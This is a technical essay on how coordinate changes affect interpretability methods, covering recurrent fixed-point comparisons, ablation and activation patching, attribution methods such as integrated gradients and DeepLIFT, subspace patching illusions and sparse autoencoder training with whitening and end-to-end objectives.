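The networks' fixed points were much more alike. In the first task, a network had to remember the latest value, 1 or −1, on each of three input channels. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and unstable ones between them that directed the network's state from one stable point to another. To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting graphs of transitions between fixed points were very similar across architectures.

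The second task was to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. Networks had one fixed point per frequency, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle roughly matched that frequency. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals, for which the networks had approximate lines of fixed points. The arrangement grouped by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. The simplest architecture stored the running sum along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the others spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1.

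Some of this agreement follows from the tasks. A network that must hold any of eight memories for an unlimited time needs at least eight separate stable states or cycles. The method also requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the networks that differed in the memory task, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The unstable points and the transitions are stronger evidence of a shared solution, because the task alone doesn't determine them.

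Fixed points survive every reversible change of coordinates. If $h'=g(h)$, the rewritten network applies $F'=g\circ F\circ g^{-1}$ (leaving out the input, which is constant). When $F(h^*)=h^*$,

$$F'(g(h^*))=g(F(h^*))=g(h^*),$$

so $g(h^*)$ is a fixed point of the rewritten network. If $g$ and its inverse are smooth, the chain rule gives the new Jacobian as $J'=GJG^{-1}$, where $G$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $h^*$. Matrices related in this way have the same eigenvalues.

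Only the rank of a feed-forward layer's Jacobian is unaffected by coordinate changes, because the coordinates before and after the layer can change independently. A recurrent network returns to the same space at every step, and at a fixed point to the same state, so the same $G$ appears on both sides of the Jacobian there. This leaves much more than rank to compare, even under wide coordinate freedom.

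For example, let $F(h)=\sqrt h$ for positive $h$. It has a fixed point at 1, where its slope is 1/2. In the coordinate $h'=\log h$, the network halves its state at each step, so the fixed point is at 0 and the slope is still 1/2. At $h=4$, which isn't a fixed point, the slope is 1/4 in the old coordinate and 1/2 in the new one. The argument is therefore exact only at true fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also include states that move very slowly, and a state's speed depends on the coordinates.

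The change of coordinates also has to be smooth in both directions. The map $g(h)=h^3$ is continuous and reversible, but its inverse has no derivative at 0. This map turns a network that multiplies its state by 1/2 into one that multiplies it by 1/8, so the eigenvalue changes while the stable fixed point remains. *DFORM* (2024) compares dynamics under a looser equivalence of this kind. In continuous-time linear systems, the sign of an eigenvalue's real part determines stability. DFORM's similarity score for these systems averaged 0.98 when all the signs agreed and −0.09 when none did.

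Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, propose counting two recurrent systems $f$ and $g$ as the same computation if some reversible map $h$ between their states satisfies $h\circ f=g\circ h$. A popular method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), approximates each system by a matrix that acts on a list of measurements of the state, then looks for an orthogonal matrix that turns one into the other. Godara and colleagues show that DSA can miss equivalent systems, because a change of coordinates on the states often acts on the measurements by a matrix that isn't orthogonal. It can also match systems that aren't equivalent, because many orthogonal matrices don't come from any change of coordinates on the states. Their own method searches only among maps of the states. In their tests it recognized systems that were equivalent by construction, but they always gave it a family of candidate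 maps that included the right one.

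## Attribution, ablation and patching

To find out which parts of a network produce a particular output, researchers usually change a hidden state and see how the output changes. Ablation removes part of the state, for instance by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces part of the state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Attribution methods instead use a formula, often based on gradients, to divide the output among neurons or input features without changing the state.

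### Which edits survive which rewritings

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with facts about landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

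An edit of this kind turns a hidden state $h$ into another state $E(h)$. Following the same procedure after a change of coordinates $g$ gives an edit $E'$. The two edits agree if $E'(g(h))=g(E(h))$ for every state $h$. The table lists the coordinate changes for which this holds.

| Edit | Changes of coordinates it survives |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole state with another input's state | All reversible maps |
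| Replace it with the mean state, or interpolate between two states | Affine maps |
| Set it to zero | Invertible linear maps |
| Remove a subspace by orthogonal projection | Orthogonal maps and uniform rescaling |
| Set one neuron to zero | Permutations and rescaling of single neurons |

If the replacement is another input's state $a$, the recipe gives $g(a)$ in the new coordinates, whatever $g$ is. For the mean, $g$ has to send the average of any set of states to the average of their images. Affine maps do this, and no other continuous maps do. The same argument covers interpolation. Setting the state to zero requires $g(0)=0$, which rules out shifts. (Some nonlinear maps also leave the origin in place, but they form no class in the earlier list.)

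An orthogonal projection removes a subspace $S$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. A linear change $D$ turns $S$ into $DS$, so the projection stays orthogonal only if $D$ sends vectors perpendicular to $S$ to vectors perpendicular to $DS$. This holds for every subspace only if $D$ is an orthogonal map or a uniform rescaling of one. Setting neuron $i$ to zero subtracts $e_ie_i^\top h$, which becomes $(De_i)(D^{-\top}e_i)^\top h'$, where $h' = Dh$. This removes a single neuron $j$ only if $De_i$ and $D^{-\top}e_i$ both point along the axis $e_j$. For this to hold for every neuron, $D$ must have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Sweeney's theorem about sparse edits and signed permutations is the orthogonal case.

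The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters in real transformers. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a constant vector to its values, and the layer adds another to its output. Attention weights sum to 1, so adding $c$ to a head's value constant adds $c$ to its weighted average of the values. Subtracting $W_Oc$ from the layer's constant cancels this change, and the model computes the same function as before. But setting the head's average to zero now gives a layer output that differs by $W_Oc$ between the two versions. Replacing the average with its mean over many inputs gives the same output in both.

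Patching a whole hidden state gives the same result under the widest range of coordinate changes, but it can also be the least informative edit. In a plain chain of layers, replacing the entire hidden state at any layer with the state from another input always produces that other input's output. A patch becomes informative when it replaces only part of the state. The architecture defines some parts, such as one attention head or the hidden state at one token, and patching one of them gives the same result under any reversible change of coordinates within that part. Patching a single neuron gives the same result only if the coordinate change reorders neurons or applies a reversible function to each neuron separately.

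### Gradient times activation

Multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it is an alternative to ablating every neuron that takes less compute. In the two-neuron example, the gradient is the readout. For $v=(0,1)$ and the readout $(1,1)$, the products are 0 and 1, so the whole output is attributed to the second neuron. In the new coordinates, $v$ is $(1,1)$ and the readout is $(1,0)$. The products are now 1 and 0, so the total is still 1, but all of it is attributed to the first neuron.

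The total stays the same because it is $w^\top h$, the pairing of a readout with a state. Its division among neurons is almost completely arbitrary under invertible linear maps. Suppose the total isn't zero, and choose any list $a$ of at least two numbers, one per neuron, with that total. Some $D$ sends $h$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ and sends the states that the old readout scores as zero to those that $a$ scores as zero. The new readout is then $a$, so the credits are exactly the chosen numbers. For $v$, the matrix

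$$D=\begin{pmatrix}100&1\\101&1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives the first neuron a credit of 100 and the second a credit of −99.

Permuting or rescaling neurons does not change each neuron's attribution score, the product of its activation and gradient, because multiplying an activation by a nonzero number divides its gradient by the same number. Sign flips are also rescalings, which is why Sweeney's audit of attribution lists recovered every entry once he mapped the coordinate numbers back. The scores are therefore well defined for the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, where the weights can compensate only for permutations and rescalings. In the residual stream, a rotation can redistribute the scores, so a ranking of coordinates needs separate evidence that the axes are meaningful.

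Attributions also depend on the choice of output. Adding the same vector to every row of the final readout matrix leaves the probabilities unchanged, a symmetry that Zhao and colleagues list for softmax, but the addition changes each neuron's credit for a single logit. Attributing the difference between two logits avoids this problem because the added vector cancels.

### Integrated gradients over hidden states

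A gradient describes only small changes around the current state, so it can miss a neuron's effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $F(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there gives $x$ no credit. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. They apply it to inputs, but one can also treat the later layers as a function $F$ of a hidden state $h$ and choose a baseline state $b$:

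$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(h_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\big(b+\alpha(h-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The credits add up to $F(h)-F(b)$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This total stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates, as long as we convert the baseline along with the state.

Each neuron's share is as arbitrary as before. A linear change sends straight lines to straight lines, multiplies $h-b$ by $D$, and multiplies the average gradient by $D^{-\top}$. In the two-neuron example with a zero baseline, the credit for $v$ again moves from the second neuron to the first. Other methods don't escape this. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that for a linear model with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give the same attributions. (Occlusion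 sets one variable to zero and measures the drop in the output.)

A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter the credits even if it doesn't mix neurons. Let $F=h_1h_2$, with both activations equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Each neuron gets a credit of 1/2. If we replace $h_1$ with its square root $s$, the function becomes $s^2h_2$, and the credits become 2/3 and 1/3. The credits change because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, and different paths give different attributions, as Sundararajan and colleagues note. They prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable variables with equal values. But whether two neurons are interchangeable also depends on the coordinates. Swapping them doesn't change the output when the readout is $(1,1)$, but a change of basis can turn that readout into $(1,0)$, and then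 swapping them does change it.

The baseline adds a dependence on the origin. Shifting every state by $t$ and then using a baseline of zero gives the same result as using a baseline of $-t$ in the old coordinates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which zero and mean baselines, for the same model and input, gave opposite signs for most features. It considers this a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Tests that compare attribution methods often replace the highest-scoring features with baseline values and track the output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the resulting ranking of methods is also highly sensitive to the values chosen.

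### Equal functions, equal input attributions

Credit is better defined for input features than for hidden coordinates, because pixels and words have fixed identities. The hidden layers are then only an intermediate step, so we can require that their coordinates not affect the result. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance is stronger. It requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, however different their hidden layers are. They argue that training could end at either of two sets of weights for the same function, and that attributions shouldn't depend on which.

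Gradients satisfy the axiom because they are derivatives of the function itself. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the Jacobians of the steps before and after a hidden layer, the chain rule gives $J_2J_1$ as the gradient with respect to the input. A change of hidden coordinates with Jacobian $G$ turns this into $(J_2G^{-1})(GJ_1)$, which is the same product. Integrated gradients inherit the property, and so do SmoothGrad and SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

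DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards through the network with their own rules. DeepLIFT replaces each gradient with a discrete slope, the change in a unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this can violate the axiom with two networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$
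$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1\ge1$, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If $x_1<1$, neither is positive, so both networks return 0. Both return 1 at the input $(3,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. DeepLIFT multiplies the changes 3 and −1 by this slope and gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The first inner ReLU rises from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the credits are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different credits for the two networks.

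Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that discrete slopes don't obey the chain rule. The rule does hold in the formula they give, because it has only one intermediate variable, whose change cancels. The problem arises when several inputs enter one nonlinear unit, because the start and end values then don't determine how much of the change each input caused.

This counterexample isn't a change of coordinates. The hidden units of $f$ distinguish $x_1=0.2$ from $x_1=0.7$ and those of $g$ don't, so no reversible map connects them. Adding a matrix $D$ followed by $D^{-1}$ doesn't change the attributions from DeepLIFT's basic rule, because the rule treats linear layers exactly and the two matrices cancel. The $z^+$ rule, a common version of LRP, fails even this weaker test because it passes credit back only through positive contributions. For example, a network that returns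 $a$ and ignores $b$ can have its hidden state rewritten as $(a+99b,\,99b)$, with the output equal to the first number minus the second. When $a=b=1$, the $z^+$ rule gives all the credit to the first number, then passes 1% of it to $a$ and 99% to $b$, even though $b$ has no effect on the output.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates the same failure in VGG19, an image classifier. Its test disconnects the classifier from some regions of the image, so a correct method should give those regions no credit. Adding a linear layer left the classifier's function unchanged but moved nearly all the $z^+$ credit to the disconnected regions. The layer was designed to cause this error, so the result doesn't show how large the error usually is.

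Different methods can satisfy the axiom and still disagree. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over the possible orders of switching the variables from baseline to input, give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. An attribution can also satisfy the axiom without being informative. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for smooth models, a broad class of methods gives gradient times input plus a remainder, and suggests that the known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to highlight edges, may carry over to these methods.

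One can also defend methods that violate the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues want to explain a network's input-output behavior, and say they haven't addressed "the logic employed by the network". The networks $f$ and $g$ differ in that logic. In $g$ the threshold of 1 applies to $x_1$ alone, and DeepLIFT subtracts it from the credit of $x_1$. In $f$ the threshold applies after the inputs are combined, and DeepLIFT scales both credits down. Someone who wants to know how a network works should want to detect this difference. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the opposing view, that such attributions may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure.

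I think the defence only partly succeeds for claims about mechanism. Full implementation invariance can't apply to internal units, because two networks with equal outputs may have no corresponding units. But the defence doesn't justify the $z^+$ rule in the example with $a$ and $b$, where the rewritten layer contains the same information and the rule credits an input the network ignores. A sensible requirement for claims about mechanism is that they hold under reversible rewritings and still distinguish $f$ from $g$.

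### Patching a subspace

To test whether a network stores a feature along a direction, researchers patch only that direction. With a unit vector $v$, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B+\big(v^\top h_A-v^\top h_B\big)\,v.$$

This formula uses $v$ both as the displacement to add and as the readout that measures how much to add. Using $v$ as the readout makes the complement, the part of the state that the patch leaves unchanged, everything perpendicular to $v$. A general patch needs a separate readout $r$ with $r^\top v=1$, and adds $r^\top(h_A-h_B)$ times $v$. If the researcher converts both $r$ and $v$ correctly, the patch stays the same under every affine change of coordinates. If the researcher instead sets $r=v$ in each coordinate system, it stays the same only under changes that preserve angles.

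In the two-neuron example, patching from $u=(1,0)$ into $v=(0,1)$ along the first axis gives $(1,1)$ and raises the output from 1 to 2. In the new coordinates the direction is still $(1,0)$, but the states are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which have the same first coordinate, so the patch does nothing. The results differ because the change of coordinates preserves the direction but changes its complement.

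Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can also mislead when the coordinates stay fixed. Their simplest network has three hidden units with activations $(x,0,x)$ and the readout $(0,2,1)$, so it returns $x$. They call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third transmits the signal. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit's activation. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, and the patch changed the output by activating the second.

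They found the same pattern in GPT-2. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John then gave something to someone, and it must supply the name "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributes little to the task. They also found such directions for facts, and showed that patching along one is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

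In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the component that the next weight matrix ignores and patching along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, they consider the direction suspect. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees transmits the signal. The remaining component of $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

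That calculation leaves the remaining component shorter than a unit vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales it to length 1, and expect this to make the apparent illusion larger. In this example rescaling makes it smaller, because patching along $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$ gives the state $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and an output of 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the same remaining component after rescaling, so it passes as well. With a single output there is only one direction left to patch, so the test can't distinguish the two cases.

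Their deeper objection is that whether a unit is dormant depends on the choice of basis. If we describe the same three units by $p=h_1+h_2$, $q=h_1-h_2$ and $h_3$, the hidden state becomes $(x,x,x)$ and the output becomes $p-q+h_3$, or $x-x+x$. All three units now vary with the input and affect the output, and the supposedly misleading patch replaces $p$. Makelov and colleagues mention this equivalent view themselves, but find it implausible that so many feed-forward layers contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel.

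Whether a patched state could occur naturally doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as the change between them is reversible. But this test can't distinguish the misleading patch from a patch to the third unit, because neither produces a state that occurs naturally. Every input gives a state of the form $(x,0,x)$, while the misleading patch produces $(3,2,1)$ and patching the third unit produces $(1,0,5)$.

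The dispute over the experiments is partly about what to measure. Wu and colleagues point out that patches in GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the predicted name as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the original examples. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits, which can shrink considerably without changing the answer. The patches' low accuracy limits how often this direction would have misled anyone, but it doesn't affect the algebra of the small example.

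A successful patch thus shows that the edit can control the output, but locating the feature takes further evidence. Makelov and colleagues provide such evidence for a direction they consider genuine in the same GPT-2 task. Earlier work on the circuit had indicated where to look, and they tested the direction's role with experiments beyond its effect on the final answer. They also argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than patches inside feed-forward layers, whose output matrices map many directions to zero.

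## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of error measure

Patching tests a direction that a researcher already has, often one found with a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea of superposition, that a network represents more features than it has neurons. In that case, no choice of axes can give every feature its own coordinate, so the autoencoder learns a long list of directions and represents each hidden state with only a few of them.

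### Encoder, dictionary and penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the hidden states of one layer. From a state $h$ with $d$ coordinates, its encoder computes a code $a$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$, and its decoder turns the code back into a state:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_da+b_d.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are called the dictionary. Each column is a direction that should correspond to one feature, and the matching entry of $a$ is that feature's strength. Training minimizes the average of

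$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of the code to zero.

Without a further rule, training could lower the penalty without changing $\hat h$ by halving the code and doubling the dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore keep every dictionary column at length 1. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes an alternative, which multiplies each $a_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column. Other autoencoders replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, or penalize the number of active entries instead of their sum.

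### What an invertible map preserves

Suppose the hidden states have an exact sparse decomposition $h=Fa$, where the columns of $F$ are the features. After an invertible change of coordinates,

$$Dh=(DF)a.$$

The dictionary changes, as Cain notes, but the code does not, so the same features are active on the same inputs with the same strengths. If an encoder with weights $W_e$ computes the code from $h$, an encoder with weights $W_eD^{-1}$ computes the same code from $Dh$.

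Applying an invertible map $D$ also preserves the uniqueness of sparse codes. If every set of $2k$ columns of $F$ is linearly independent, no state has two different codes with at most $k$ active features each, because their difference would be a nonzero vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries that $F$ maps to zero. Invertible maps preserve linear independence, so the same holds for $DF$.

Sparse codes therefore keep some of the meaning that the sparsity of weight matrices loses when any choice of coordinates is allowed. A sparse code can still be trivial because, as Braun and colleagues point out, a large enough dictionary could contain one column for every data point. Nonlinear changes of coordinates generally destroy the decomposition, because they don't map a sum of features to the sum of the mapped features.

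Trained autoencoders only approximate the hidden states, so what they learn depends on how the training loss weights different errors. If we move an autoencoder to the new coordinates, its error becomes $D(h-\hat h)$. Training a new autoencoder on $Dh$ is therefore like training on the original states with errors weighted by $D^\top D$, the same matrix that alters angles. This matrix also changes the column lengths that enter the sparsity penalty. The old autoencoder can still be expressed in the new coordinates, but training may now produce a different one.

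### How a feature can disappear

Suppose half the inputs give the hidden state $(1,0)$ and the other half give $(0,2)$. The network adds the two coordinates, so it returns 1 or 2. Let the autoencoder have a single dictionary element $w=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, no biases and no penalty. The best reconstruction of $h$ is its projection onto $w$, so the average error is

$$\tfrac12\big(5-\cos^2\theta-4\sin^2\theta\big).$$

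This is smallest at $\theta=90^\circ$. The autoencoder keeps the second feature and drops the first.

We now divide the second coordinate by 4 and multiply its readout weight by 4. The states become $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, and the network still returns 1 and 2. The average error becomes $\tfrac12(1.25-\cos^2\theta-0.25\sin^2\theta)$, which is smallest at $\theta=0$, so the autoencoder now keeps the first feature and drops the second. If we replace the hidden states with their reconstructions, the network returns 0 and 2 before the rescaling but 1 and 0 after it.

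A larger dictionary doesn't prevent this if there is a sparsity penalty. With columns of length 1, the entries of the code add up to at least $\lVert\hat h\rVert$, by the triangle inequality. The loss on a state is therefore at least $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\hat h\rVert$. The best reconstruction is $h$ shortened by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $h$ is shorter than that. Suppose $\lambda=1.2$ and the dictionary has one element for each feature. In the old coordinates the states have lengths 1 and 2, so both features activate, with strengths 0.4 and 1.4. In the new coordinates the second state has length 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the second feature never activates.

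The usual score for reconstruction also depends on the coordinates. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance as one minus the summed variance of the errors divided by the summed variance of the activations. The autoencoder that keeps only the second feature explains 80% of the variance in the old coordinates, but 20% when it is carried over to the new ones.

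Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 Small that has high variance but little effect on the output after the first token. It is the first principal component of the residual stream before layer 10, and it nearly coincides with the direction of the very large activations at the first token. At later tokens, replacing a state's component along this direction with one from another input changed the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of only 0.01, the smallest effect among the first 30 principal components. A standard autoencoder still reconstructed the component faithfully. In a map of the dictionaries, the standard autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from this direction, while an autoencoder they trained partly on the network's outputs had 2 features in the same region.

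In a transformer, this dependence on coordinates matters least in the residual stream, where the weights can't compensate for uneven stretching of the coordinates. It matters more for an attention head's values and for states read after the normalization gains are applied.

### Rotations and the optimizer

If $Q$ is orthogonal, training on $Qh$ can be exactly equivalent to training on $h$. For each autoencoder on the original states, define a rotated one by

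$$W_e'=W_eQ^\top,\qquad W_d'=QW_d,\qquad b_e'=b_e,\qquad b_d'=Qb_d.$$

The transformed autoencoder's code on $Qh$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eQ^\top Qh+b_e)$, which equals the original code because $Q^\top Q=I$. Its reconstruction is $Q\hat h$. Since $Q$ preserves lengths, the squared error and the lengths of the dictionary columns stay the same. The sparsity penalty and the top-k choice are then unchanged too, so the two autoencoders always have equal losses.

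To extend this to the whole of training, list all the parameters as one vector $\theta$. The rotated autoencoder has parameters $R\theta$, where $R$ rotates each encoder row and each dictionary column and is itself orthogonal. Since $L'(R\theta)=L(\theta)$, the chain rule gives $\nabla L'(R\theta)=R\nabla L(\theta)$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then gives

$$R\theta-\eta\nabla L'(R\theta)=R\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

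If the two runs start from corresponding parameters and see the same data in the same order, they still correspond after every step. Rescaling the columns to length 1 preserves this correspondence because it commutes with rotation. In practice each run draws its own starting parameters, so rotation must also leave their distribution unchanged. This holds for independent zero-mean Gaussian entries of equal variance, but not for independent uniform entries.

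The argument doesn't hold for Adam, because Adam's steps depend on the axes. Sweeney shows that signed permutations are the largest group of orthogonal maps under which Adam's stored averages of squared gradients can be converted from the old axes to the new ones. Any other rotation would require off-diagonal terms that Adam doesn't store. The result is algebraic, and he did not test it in a training run. Braun and colleagues train their autoencoders with Adam, so rotating the residual stream could change which features they find, even though it leaves their loss function unchanged. A fair test of the size of this effect would compare autoencoders trained on rotated and unrotated states, using the difference between random seeds as a baseline.

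A researcher who already has a trained autoencoder can avoid the problem by converting it instead of training a new one. Sweeney's conversion rules preserve the code and the reconstruction loss under any recorded signed permutation, but he had to estimate the map between different models. When he moved an autoencoder from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version, keeping the original coordinates gave the lowest normalized error, 0.673, compared with 0.942 for a fitted signed permutation and 1.115 for a fitted orthogonal map.

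### Training on whitened activations

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested how whitening the activations, a change of coordinates, affects the features that autoencoders learn. They trained autoencoders with and without whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 elements. For each model and dictionary size, they used three penalty strengths for ReLU autoencoders and two values of $k$ for top-k ones, which gave 20 pairs of autoencoders with and without whitening. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens.

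They scored the results on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature classifies inputs in 35 yes-or-no tasks. Another test deletes features to remove a misleading correlation, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. A third checks whether deleting the features for one class harms only the probe for that class. The cross-entropy score measures how well the network predicts the next token when the reconstructions replace its original activations.

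| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-k | Top-k, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted deletion | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in the two deletion tests for top-k autoencoders. The paper reports the gain in targeted deletion as 372%, but the whitened ReLU autoencoders still score below the unwhitened top-k ones. The ReLU comparison is also complicated because the same penalty strength can produce a different number of active features after whitening. Top-k autoencoders keep $k$ fixed, and for them only the probing gain remains, which makes it the most convincing of the three gains.

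Whitening is invertible, so these results show that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the coordinates in which it learns. They are weaker evidence about the error measure. According to the paper's description of the method, the encoder and decoder work in whitened coordinates, but the training code converts the reconstruction back before computing the squared error. An error in a given direction therefore counts the same with or without whitening. Whitening does change the starting point, the gradient steps, and the scale on which the penalty or the top-k rule compares features. However, Sarawatula and Klindt also write that whitening gives equal importance to all directions, which would better fit an error measured in whitened coordinates.

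The method converts back to the original coordinates before measuring the error, so the result depends on the inner product in those coordinates. If the error were also measured in whitened coordinates, any invertible change of the original states would only rotate the whitened ones, and the argument about rotations would apply.

Sarawatula and Klindt explain the gains with a simulation in which two sparse, independent sources produce two-dimensional states. The dictionary that gives the sparsest code differs from the true one before whitening but largely agrees with it afterward. Algebra supports this result when there are as many features as dimensions. If the sources have variance 1, the states have covariance $FF^\top$, so a whitening matrix $W$ satisfies $(WF)(WF)^\top=I$ and the whitened features are perpendicular. The simulation covers only this easier case. With more features than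 dimensions, as in superposition, the whitened features can't all be perpendicular.

The experiment doesn't establish that whitened coordinates are the right ones. It compares them only with the model's own coordinates, and features score higher on the probing tasks when they match concepts people have labelled. Whitening made the autoencoders slightly worse on the cross-entropy score, which is the measure closest to the network's computation.

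### Training against the network's outputs

If the aim is to find the features that the network uses, squared error is only a proxy in any coordinates. Braun and colleagues therefore train autoencoders end to end. They replace the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the frozen network, and minimize the KL divergence between the new and original output distributions, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A second version also penalizes squared differences between the new and original hidden states at all later layers.

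Three autoencoders trained at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small raised the network's loss by similar amounts, between 0.125 and 0.145. The standard one used an average of 69.4 active features per token, the end-to-end one used 27.5, and the end-to-end version whose training also penalized errors at later layers used 36.8. In an automated test, the features of this last version were at least as interpretable as the standard ones. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

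The table shows which coordinate changes at the autoencoder's layer preserve each part of the objective, provided we also convert the autoencoder to the new coordinates.

| Part of the objective | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Squared error at that layer | Maps that preserve distances |
| Sum of the code, with columns of length 1 | Maps that preserve distances |
| Top-k rule, with columns of length 1 | Maps that preserve angles |
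| Top-k rule, with columns of any length | Affine maps |
| Number of active features | Affine maps |
| KL divergence between outputs | Affine maps |
| Squared error at later layers | Affine maps |

The last row assumes that the coordinates of the later layers stay fixed. Stretching those would change their squared errors.

End-to-end training with the usual penalty is only partly coordinate-free. Because each column has length 1, a feature's strength in the code is the length of its contribution to the state. Dividing a coordinate by 4 therefore divides the penalty on features along it by 4, without changing their effect on the output. With a squared error, by contrast, shrinking a direction makes the autoencoder more likely to drop its features.

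An objective can avoid this by combining the KL divergence with a penalty on the number of active features, or with a top-k rule and columns of any length. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains end-to-end autoencoders with a top-k rule and the KL divergence alone. Training still depends on the coordinates even when the objective doesn't, because ordinary gradient descent takes different steps after a stretch and may end at a different solution.

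The two-neuron example also shows that an output-only objective can leave the direction of a dictionary element undetermined. The network returns the sum of the coordinates, so an autoencoder with one element can reproduce both outputs exactly. Its encoder computes $h_1+h_2$, and its dictionary element can be any $w$ with $(1,1)\cdot w=1$. The sparsity penalty then determines the direction of $w$. The penalty is smallest for the unit vector that affects the output most, which is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. If we divide the second coordinate by 4, the readout becomes $(1,4)$ and the penalty is smallest for $(1,4)/\sqrt{17}$, which points along $(1,16)$ in the old coordinates. In effect, the penalty leads the autoencoder to add a readout to the hidden state, which is the same mistake as steering with the weights of a probe.

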